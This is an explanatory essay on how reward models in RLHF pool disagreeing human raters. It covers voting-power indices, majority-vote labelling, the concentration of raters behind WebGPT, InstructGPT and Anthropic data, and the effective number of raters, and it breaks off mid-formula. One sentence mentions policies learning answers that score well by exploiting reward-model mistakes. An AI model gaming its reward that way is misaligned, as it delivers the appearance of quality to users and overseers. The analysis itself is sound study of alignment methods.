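# Who ends up decisive when reward models pool disagreeing raters

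## How raters' labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably do what its user wants. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer that a computer could maximise, but people can say which of two answers is better. So developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

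The raters who choose between answers, also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, often disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the raters behind OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A reward model gives each answer a single number, which cannot record that seven people liked the answer and three did not. Producing that number therefore means resolving the disagreement in somebody's favour. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that training on varied raters already combines their preferences in an opaque way, and that voting theory should guide how this is done.

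### From the rater's screen to the policy

InstructGPT's raters read a prompt and four to nine answers to it. They graded each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked the answers from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine, and dropped ties. Each remaining pair is a comparison, a judgment that one answer is better than another for a given prompt.

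Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The reward model receives the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice, which may have been the right name, the caution or simply the length. It also normally receives nothing about who the rater was. Anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model is called hidden context.

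The reward model itself is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means 73 per cent. Training then minimises, averaged over all comparisons,

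loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

Suppose the reward model starts by giving both answers about South Africa the same score. The loss is then 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if training puts the Ramaphosa answer, which the rater chose, ahead by 1, and it would be 1.31 if the Zuma answer led by 1. A comparison pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gave to the rater's choice. That strength is 0.5, 0.27 and 0.73 in the three cases, so a comparison changes the model a lot when the probability is low and hardly at all when it is near 1. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the gap.

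Developers next train the language model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. A policy trained on the score alone tends to learn answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model they started with. The full objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. Its policy trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so at this stage the raters influenced it only through the reward model's scores.

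### Four places where weight enters

Developers assign weight to raters when they recruit them, screen them, merge their labels and fit the reward model, often without thinking of it that way. A group with nobody in the recruited pool has no weight, and reweighting labels later can't fix that. Screening can bring the researchers' own taste into the data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues selected about 40 contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' labels. When several raters judge the same item, developers may keep every vote or merge them into a single majority-vote label. Ouyang and colleagues mostly had nothing to merge, because they saved money by collecting only one contractor's label for most comparisons. Finally, the loss used to fit the model determines how the remaining labels trade off against each other. InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs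 in a ranking, so a ranking of nine answers counts about as much as a ranking of four, and a rater who ranks twice as many prompts counts roughly twice as much.

These decisions compound, so a group can lose most of its influence without anyone having decided that it should. In an invented example, a group makes up 20 per cent of an assistant's users and always disagrees with everyone else about some kind of prompt. Recruiters hire 100 raters, 10 of them from the group. Screening removes 5 of those 10 and nobody else, leaving 5 in 95. Three random raters then judge each item, and only the majority label is kept. The group's preference becomes the label only when at least two of the three belong to it, which happens about 0.8 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these labels puts the group's favoured answer 4.8 points behind, compared with 1.4 points if it had been fit to all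 the users.

### Weight is not power

The effective weight of a rater or group is how much the pooled result moves when their labels change and all others stay fixed. A rater is decisive when changing their vote would change the result. A near-dictator is a rater or group whose preference the result follows in nearly all cases, whatever the others say. The term is a looser version of the dictator in economist Kenneth Arrow's theory, whom Conitzer and colleagues describe as a person whose preference for A over B always becomes the group's preference, no matter what the others want.

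Effective weight is easy to compute in a small case. Ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A. With no other data, the best-fitting reward gap is log(7/3), or 0.85. If one of the seven switches to B, the gap falls to log(6/4), or 0.41. That rater moves the gap by 0.44 but is not decisive about the order, since A stays ahead.

Retraining a large reward model once for every rater would take too much computation, but influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, can estimate similar effects without retraining. They give the rate at which a trained model changes when the weight on one training example changes slightly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this calculation practical for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B by compressing each example's gradient, the direction in which that example pushes the parameters,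 from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The paper's method calculates the influence of each comparison separately. Adding up the influences of all the comparisons one rater labelled would approximate that rater's effective weight, though less well for a rater with thousands of labels, because the method is accurate only for small changes.

A voter's power can be out of proportion to their share of the votes. If three voters hold 51, 25 and 24 votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the 100 to pass, the first voter decides every outcome and the other two have no power. If they hold 49, 26 and 25 votes instead, any two can pass a proposal together but none can alone, so all three have equal power, even though the first has nearly twice as many votes as either of the others.

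In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), the lawyer John Banzhaf defined a voter's power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that voter could alter the outcome by changing their vote. The voter is called pivotal, or decisive, in those combinations. Three voters can vote yes or no in eight combinations. If they hold 49, 26 and 25 votes and a majority wins, each is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens in four of the eight, so each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. If they hold 51, 25 and 24 votes, the first has an index of 1 and the others have 0. Dividing a voter's number of pivotal combinations by the total for all voters gives that voter's share of power.

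| Votes held | Combinations in which each voter is pivotal | Share of power |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 25, 24 | 8, 0, 0 (of 8) | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 49, 26, 25 | 4, 4, 4 (of 8) | 33% each |
| 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 28, 4, 4, 4, 4 (of 32) | 64%, then 9% each |

*Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2018) reproduces the figures in the bottom row from Banzhaf's early work. The largest member has four times the votes of the smallest and seven times the power, while the member with two votes gets no extra power from the second.

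A bloc has even more power when the other votes are scattered. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) calculated the power of one voter with 20 per cent of the votes when equal small voters share the rest. The large voter has 48 per cent of the power against 50 small voters and 99.89 per cent against 300. The small votes mostly cancel out, leaving a margin that the large vote can overturn. In the same way, a group of raters who vote alike could decide almost every outcome with a fifth of the labels if everyone else's votes scattered at random.

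The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if all voters tossed coins. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it, because coin-tossing predicts too many close results in large electorates. Raters do not fit the assumption either, since two coin-tossers would agree half the time, while InstructGPT's raters agreed 73 per cent of the time. If each of Petróczy's 300 small voters had a 70 per cent chance of voting yes, the bloc would be pivotal in well under 1 per cent of votes. Banzhaf himself said that the index measures the power inherent in the rules and not anyone's actual influence in a given election, so measuring raters' actual influence requires their labels.

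### How the threshold comes back

In an election decided by majority, voters with 25 and 24 votes have no power if a third voter has 51. A reward model averages labels instead of applying a threshold, so smaller groups can still change the score. Suppose three groups of raters supply 51%, 25% and 24% of the labels on a single pair. If the largest group prefers A and the others prefer B, the fitted gap is log(51/49), or 0.04 in favour of A. If the 25% group switches to A, the gap rises by 1.11 to log(76/24), or 1.15.

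*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes another way the analogy with elections fails. Voters in the textbook case all rank the same short list of candidates, while each rater sees a small sample of an endless supply of prompts and answers. The reward model must therefore score answers that nobody has judged. Because there is also no guarantee about who judges what, a rater with 1 per cent of all labels may have supplied every label on some narrow topic and be close to a dictator there. When many answers compete, the scores, on one reading, follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by its average rate of winning against all the others.

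The policy then trains on the scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. It does so whether that answer leads by 0.04 or by 1.15, so a 51 per cent majority of raters again determines which answer the policy gives.

The penalty softens this by a calculable amount. For two answers, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the optimal policy gives each answer with probability proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the answer and p is the share of people who prefer it. With β = 1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the policy would give A 51 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the exponent is 50. The ratio 51/49 raised to the 50th power is 7.4,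 so A would appear 88 per cent of the time, and a split of 55 to 45 would give odds above 20,000 to 1. These figures assume a perfectly fitted reward model and a policy trained all the way to its optimum. Real training falls short of both, so the figures show the direction of the effect, not what InstructGPT did.

A weak penalty (low β) exaggerates the majority preference among raters, but raising β creates a different problem by preserving more of the reference model's existing preferences. Suppose the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and 70 per cent of raters prefer the other. At β = 1, the trained model still gives the raters' favourite only about 2 per cent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

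### Three reasons why raters disagree

How much weight a dissenting rater should get depends on why they dissent. Some dissent is careless, because people tire, skim or click the wrong button. In these cases the right label is the one the same person would have given with full attention, and weights should depend on accuracy. If raters err independently, Bayes' rule gives a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, compared with 0.4 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time and zero for one who guesses. Standard RLHF treats all disagreement as this kind of error. As Conitzer and colleagues note, it assumes that every choice reflects one true reward, apart from noise.

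Careful raters can also read the instructions differently and so answer different questions. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but their instructions for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Two careful raters following different sets of instructions could label a helpful but risky answer in opposite ways. Unclear prompts can cause similar disagreements, and raters marked about 8 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The developer has to decide which question the labels should answer, then give no weight on that comparison to a label that answers the other question, however good the rater. The rater's general reliability score shouldn't be lowered, because clearer instructions would make their judgment usable again.

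Raters who pay attention and share an interpretation can still disagree because they hold different values. They may weigh candour against kindness differently, or find different jokes offensive. Accuracy rates can't determine how much weight each rater's labels should get, because there is no agreed right label to measure accuracy against. Any choice of weights is a position on whose preferences should count. Giving each person equal weight is one such position. Ouyang and colleagues suggest another, that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight than an average would give them.

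A label that goes against the others looks the same in the data whether it is a mistake or sincere dissent. Even one person's choices can shift with fatigue, mood and framing, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* points out, and some raters may hold no stable preference at all. Min and colleagues used influence functions to flag suspect labels in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and people who checked 100 of the flagged comparisons found 47 mislabelled. The method is therefore useful for catching errors, but it flags any label that makes the reward model worse at predicting a validation set the researchers assembled. If that set reflects majority taste, the method will flag sincere dissent too.

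A comparison is contested when raters disagree on it for reasons other than carelessness. Identifying contested comparisons requires labels from more than one rater. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, so we can't tell which of those were contested.

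## Majority-vote labels and the votes they drop

Many dataset builders who pay several people to judge the same comparison keep only the majority label, which discards the information about where raters disagreed. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, three experts judged each pair of long answers. The builders kept the majority verdict and removed pairs on which the experts gave three different verdicts or the majority called a tie.

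Majority labels can affect how reward models are evaluated, even models that never trained on them. The public dataset MultiPref has four raters' labels for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on one of the four labels, picked at random to imitate typical RLHF data, and tests them against the majority label. A reward model that had learned a minority's preference would score lower on such a test.

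### How panel size changes the label

Suppose 60 per cent of a pool of raters prefer answer A, 40 per cent prefer B, and everyone votes sincerely. One rater picked at random yields the label A 60 per cent of the time. With three raters, A wins if all three choose it, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to get exactly two, each with a probability of 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, so together they add 0.432. The total is 0.648. For any odd number of raters n, and a share p of the pool that prefers A,

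P(label A) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

Adding two raters changes the label only if the panel stood one vote apart and both newcomers side with the losing answer. If A was losing by one vote, that happens with probability p². If A was winning by one, it happens with probability (1 − p)². Combining the two cases, A's chance of winning rises by

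C(n, (n−1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2) × (2p − 1).

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so enlarging the panel always helps the larger group. Going from one rater to three raises A's chance by 4.8 points, and going from three to five raises it by another 3.5.

| Raters on the panel | Label is A | Label is B | Chance that a given panel member is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
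| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 48% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 10% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% | 1% |

The people who prefer B still make up 40 per cent of the average panel in the bottom row. They have almost no influence on the label because a large random panel nearly always resembles the pool, where they are outnumbered. Voting together helps them only if the other raters split their votes. If the other 60 per cent split evenly between the answers, a random rater picks B 70 per cent of the time, and three-rater panels choose it 78 per cent of the time.

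When raters split 60–40 between answers A and B, a majority vote among three discards a larger share of the votes for B. A vote is lost when both other panel members choose the other answer, which happens to 36 per cent of votes for B (0.6²) and 16 per cent of votes for A (0.4²). Across 1,000 such comparisons, majority rule would discard about 432 of the 1,200 votes for B and 288 of the 1,800 for A. A reward model trained on the majority labels therefore learns from a 65–35 split instead of 60–40, which widens the gap between its scores for the two answers. A developer who instead spent the money on one label for each of 3,000 comparisons, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would preserve B's 40 per cent share.

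### When dropping votes is the point

The table is also the best argument for majority voting if we take A to be the correct answer and p to be the chance that a rater chooses it. Three raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 64.8 per cent of the time. Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority of a large enough panel is almost certainly correct, assuming that the voters err independently and are each right more than half the time. The gain comes quickly with better raters. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the error rate falls from 10 per cent with one rater to 2.8 per cent with three and 0.9 per cent with five.

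When the question is whether an answer names the right president of South Africa, the dropped votes are mostly mistakes, and the developer is right to drop them. This reasoning assumes that one of the alternatives is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*. On a matter of taste or values, 64.8 per cent is only the larger group's inflated share of the labels, not an accuracy rate.

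Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, would resolve disagreement on tasks such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, but preserve it on tasks such as identifying sexist or political language. They also reject treating every vote as valid, because labels on subjective tasks contain mistakes too.

Even when items have a correct answer, a small panel can serve some groups worse than others. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulates raters whose accuracy varies with the group an item belongs to. When most raters were right more than half the time, adding raters moved the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels towards its true value. Majority voting still exaggerated the difference with fewer than 15 raters, and panels in real datasets usually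 have three to five. When most raters did worse than chance, adding raters did not correct the difference.

### Whose labels match the majority

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested whether majority labels represent all raters equally well. They compared each rater's labels with the majority labels on eight tasks from three public datasets, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. On whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 raters who judged whether texts were positive or negative in sentiment.

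The sentiment dataset also recorded the raters' race, gender and politics. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Political moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but neither those differences nor the one between men and women was significant.

The racial gap is small next to the variation within each group. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.27, and the gap is about a fifth of that. If the scores followed bell curves, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that a randomly chosen White rater matched the majority better than a randomly chosen Black rater. The significance is also less secure than the p-value suggests, because the test's reported degrees of freedom imply 2,390 data points, yet the dataset has only 1,481 raters. If the analysis counted some raters more than once, it overstated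 the evidence.

A low kappa does not show why a rater disagreed. The sentiment raters labelled about 40 texts each on average, so chance alone could change a rater's kappa a good deal. Kappa also does not measure effective weight, since a rater who always votes with two colleagues agrees perfectly with the majority label but is never decisive.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination and says it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The results of Prabhakaran and colleagues are consistent with this on race but not on gender, and the effect they measured is much weaker than the review's language implies. Their stronger finding is that, in several tasks, the majority label was a poor guide to what a large share of individual raters had said.

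### Hateful or merely offensive

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network, for a dataset called *HateXplain*. They gave 621 crowdworkers a trial task, kept 253, and had three of them label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The majority label became the final one. The researchers set aside 919 posts on which all three raters gave different labels.

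In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual votes. Raters had split on 48.7 per cent of the training posts and on 950 test posts. On 405 of those 950 (42.6 per cent), every vote was either "hateful" or "offensive". The researchers interpret these 405 splits as a difference in values, with raters drawing the line between offence and hatred in different places.

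The cluster is real but moderate. It accounts for 42.6 per cent of two-to-one splits, whereas an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would give each pair a third. Careless raters would also confuse neighbouring categories more often than distant ones. The study's chi-square test supports a different finding, that split votes were more common on posts labelled offensive (67.9 per cent) than on those labelled hateful (50.5 per cent) or normal (35.5 per cent). Error alone could also produce that ordering, because "offensive" sits between the other two labels and can be confused with either.

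The study then trained three classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from vote shares, so a two-to-one vote became 67 and 33 per cent. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged them to make its prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits |
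|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One output per rater, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training recovers what the majority vote discarded, but they measured accuracy against the majority label, whose authority they dispute. A classifier that perfectly copied one of a post's three raters, chosen at random, would score 100 per cent on unanimous posts and 67 per cent on two-to-one posts, a gap of 33 points. The gaps in the experiment were 22 to 28 points, so they are not evidence of a failure to represent the minority. The confidence figures are more informative. The classifier trained on majority labels gave its mistakes much higher confidence scores than the one that modelled raters separately, as one would expect after removing every sign of doubt from the training data.

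### Why three votes can't separate values from error

Suppose every rater would call a post offensive if paying full attention, but each mistakenly marks it hateful 40 per cent of the time. If three raters vote, all three will choose "offensive" 21.6 per cent of the time, two will 43.2 per cent of the time, one will 28.8 per cent and none will 6.4 per cent. The percentages are the same if nobody makes mistakes but 40 per cent of raters sincerely consider the post hateful. A majority vote corrects errors in the first case but overrules sincere judgments in the second, and nobody can tell which is happening from the vote counts alone.

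Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this limit but offer further evidence. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified a label. In 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", the highlights overlapped by more than half, which suggests that the raters had read the same words and judged them differently. The argument is weakened because Mathew and colleagues asked for the highlights after the vote, to justify the final class, and could not always get the original rater to do it. Two people explaining the same final label would naturally pick the same words, however each had first voted.

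There is also direct evidence of mistakes in the dataset. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with the majority label, and judged the label problematic in 335. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about an identity group. The researchers reviewed only these disagreements, so the error rate across the whole dataset is probably lower. Some of the problems also concerned the same disputed line between hateful and offensive.

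Asking the same person twice gives better evidence. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose between two answers from an AI assistant and later judged some of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. This figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate fits a simple model in which each person has a fixed favourite and picks the other answer one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Three raters with the same favourite and error rate would split on 48 per cent of comparisons. The sample is small and the task differs from judging hate speech, but the result shows how much raters can disagree even when they share the same values.

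A rater's pattern across many items also helps separate carelessness from a different standard, because careless mistakes are haphazard while a rater with a different standard disagrees with the majority in a consistent direction. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fit a simple model to each rater's labels that shows which topics, such as weapons or drugs, lead that rater to call a text unsafe. On labels produced by language models, the fitted models predicted the rater's choice more than 80 per cent of the time. This kind of analysis requires a dataset that keeps each rater's labels under a consistent identifier, which a file of majority labels does not.

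### When most people accept more than one answer

Choosing a single winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions about local culture, language and politics. Each of 107 prompts had three answers, and three participants marked every answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), a majority of the three accepted at least two of the answers. A rule that kept only the most accepted answer would discard the others. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation.

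The study attributes the pattern to Malaysia's many coexisting cultural and historical perspectives, but the 79 per cent figure does little to support that explanation. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they saw, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, an answer would have reached the two-thirds threshold 72 per cent of the time, and two or more answers would have reached it on about 80 per cent of prompts. Raters who accept answers this often would therefore produce a similar figure on any subject. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different perspectives, though the study presents only a few examples.

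Ties complicate the comparison between winners and losers. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts and the answer in position C on only 14, although A reached the threshold on 79 prompts and C on 73. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that picking one winner distorts the level of support. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided many of the wins.

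The study did not train a reward model, and a reward model would not discard the second answer as the study's calculation does. Two answers that people liked equally would get similar scores, and the second would disappear only if training then pushed the policy hard towards the top score. The study does show a weakness in the comparisons themselves, though, because a rater who must choose between A and B cannot record that both were fine or that neither was.

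### What happens after training

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same ratings merged in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity of answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale, with about three raters per answer. They then trained seven models with direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to preferences without a separate reward model.

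| How the ratings were merged | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. The likelier reason is that majority voting discards how strongly a minority objects. If two raters rate an answer's toxicity 2 out of 5 and the third rates it 5, the majority label is 2, while the average is 3. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one label per answer. Having roughly three times as many training examples could still explain part of the advantage of keeping every rating. Majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating, so most of the benefit of paying for extra raters was lost.

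A less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters more fairly. If most raters had been strict and a minority lenient, keeping the minority's ratings could have made the models more toxic.

The majority label also depends on which people the developer hired. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rate each comparison, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two pools. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as a label, and the pools chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Across the full dataset, the two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide the expert "majority" in those cases. Depending on the rule, the pools chose opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8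 per cent of comparisons.

The choice of pool did not change the ranking of the six language models in the dataset, because most of the reversals cancelled out in the averages. Jha expects the choice to affect reward models more, because they train on individual comparisons, but did not train one to test this.

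## The raters behind WebGPT, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant data

A majority vote can overrule a rater only if others judged the same item. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one rater, so that rater's choice went directly into the training data. Influence then depends mainly on who is hired and how many comparisons each rater supplies.

### A few people supplied most of the data

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues report in *WebGPT* (2021) that 56 contractors produced the model's human data. Ten contractors from the freelancing site Upwork provided about 25 per cent of the data, and 46 from the labelling company Surge AI provided about 75 per cent. The top five contractors provided around half of the total.

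The contractors completed 6,209 demonstrations of how to research a question and 21,548 comparisons. If the shares count tasks, the top five averaged about 2,800 each and the other 51 about 270. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, so the top five would have averaged roughly 500 hours each. Their published share of one half covers both kinds of work, so their share of the comparisons alone could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if they made every demonstration, to 64 per cent, if they made none.

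Anthropic's early assistant data was even more concentrated. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe about 162,000 comparisons made by raters who chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers recruited experienced US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and the roughly 20 most prolific accounted for about 80 per cent of the data. MTurk workers as a whole, rather than those hired through Upwork, also supplied about 80 per cent of the datasets, but that separate figure doesn't measure concentration.

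Bai and colleagues evaluated prolific raters mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They kept working with a selected group and did not filter anyone by agreement. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for WebGPT.

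Every comparison that entered Anthropic's dataset counted equally. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences, which gives hesitant raters less weight. If two raters each make 1,000 comparisons, and one marks 10 per cent as weak and the other 40 per cent, the dataset keeps 900 from the first and 600 from the second. WebGPT's raters kept their influence when they could not decide, because the training treated a tie as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the two scores together.

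Anthropic's raters also wrote the prompts, so a rater who liked asking about gardening could have been the only judge of answers about it. WebGPT's raters had less control over the topics, since 98 per cent of their comparisons used questions from a Reddit forum.

### Why a rater's weight is their share of the data

The link between volume and weight is exact under simple assumptions. Zhong, Ma and colleagues make the argument in an appendix to *Panacea* (2024), which proposes a language model whose users can set their own trade-offs between qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The appendix explains what goes wrong when developers train on a single pooled preference instead.

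Suppose all raters agree on how an answer scores on each quality i, written r_i, but disagree on how much each quality matters. Rater h gives quality i the weight λ_hi, and each rater's weights add up to 1. Rater h's overall score for an answer is then Σ_i λ_hi r_i, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so never changes which answer is ahead. If rater h supplies a share p_h of the data, and training maximises the average of the raters' objectives weighted by those shares, the pooled score is

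Σ_h p_h (Σ_i λ_hi r_i) = Σ_i (Σ_h p_h λ_hi) r_i.

The bracket on the right is the pooled weight on quality i. If rater h raises their own weight on that quality by 0.1, the pooled weight rises by 0.1 × p_h, so a rater's effective weight in this model is their share of the data.

If one rater supplies half the data and weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, while everyone else uses 0.4 and 0.6, the pooled weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which match nobody's. Zhong and colleagues conclude more generally that the trained model could be misaligned with every one of its raters. If answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and answer B scores the reverse, A wins by 0.2 under the pooled weights. B would win by 0.2 if the prolific rater adopted the others' weights, so that rater is decisive.

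The appendix assumes the share-weighted average rather than deriving it from Bradley-Terry fitting, which uses the raters' choices but not their scores. The difference hardly matters when the gaps are small. In the example, the prolific rater would choose A 65 per cent of the time and the others 45 per cent, which averages to 55 per cent and gives a fitted gap of 0.19, close to the linear formula's 0.2. If all the scores were ten times larger, the linear formula would give a gap of 2, but the fitted gap would be only 0.23, because a rater with a very strong preference still makes only one choice per comparison. A rater's share of the data is therefore a good first estimate of their weight, but it overstates the influence of strong preferences.

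### The effective number of raters

A count of 56 contractors overstates how many people's tastes shaped WebGPT. A better measure is

effective number = 1 / Σ_h p_h²,

which equals n when n raters supply equal amounts and falls towards 1 as one person takes over. It has a direct interpretation. If each rater's personal quirks shift their scores by independent amounts with the same variance, the variance left in the pooled score is the same as it would be with this many equal raters.

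For WebGPT, the published figures imply an effective number of raters of at most about 18. This maximum assumes that the top five raters gave 10 per cent of the data each and the other 51 gave just under 1 per cent each, so the squared shares add up to 0.055. Any unevenness within either group lowers the effective number. If the top five had given 20, 12, 8, 6 and 4 per cent, for example, it would be 14 at most. For the comparisons alone, the maximum could be anywhere between 12 and 30, depending on who made the demonstrations.

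For Anthropic, 20 raters with 4 per cent each contribute 0.032 to the sum of squared shares, which caps the effective number of raters at about 31, even if thousands of other people shared the remaining 20 per cent. The cap depends on when the researchers counted, since the pool changed during the project. If the 20 had supplied 80 per cent of only the MTurk portion, their overall share would be 64 per cent and the cap would be about 49. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so its effective number was at most about 40.

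These numbers of raters are reasonable for averaging out personal quirks. With 31 equal raters, the random part of the pooled score is 18 per cent as large as one person's, and with 18 raters it is 24 per cent. In Anthropic's results, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if pooling had removed some individual noise, although Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor.

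There were far too few raters to represent a varied public. If 5 per cent of users belong to some group and recruiters draw 20 people at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 belongs to it. With five people, the chance is 77 per cent. Real recruitment is less representative than a random draw, and Anthropic's MTurk raters all lived in the United States. Bai and colleagues had tried the international pool and found the quality considerably lower, but they relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light filtering, though their crowd was small for that purpose.

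### When prolific raters decide the result

The effective number assumes that raters' quirks are independent. Prolific raters who share a view act as a bloc, with power far out of proportion to their number. If they disagree with one another, their votes cancel and raters with small shares can decide the outcome.

Suppose the prolific raters supply a share s of the comparisons of some kind, and a fraction a of their choices favours answer A. Among everyone else the fraction is b. A's lead over B is then

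s(2a − 1) + (1 − s)(2b − 1).

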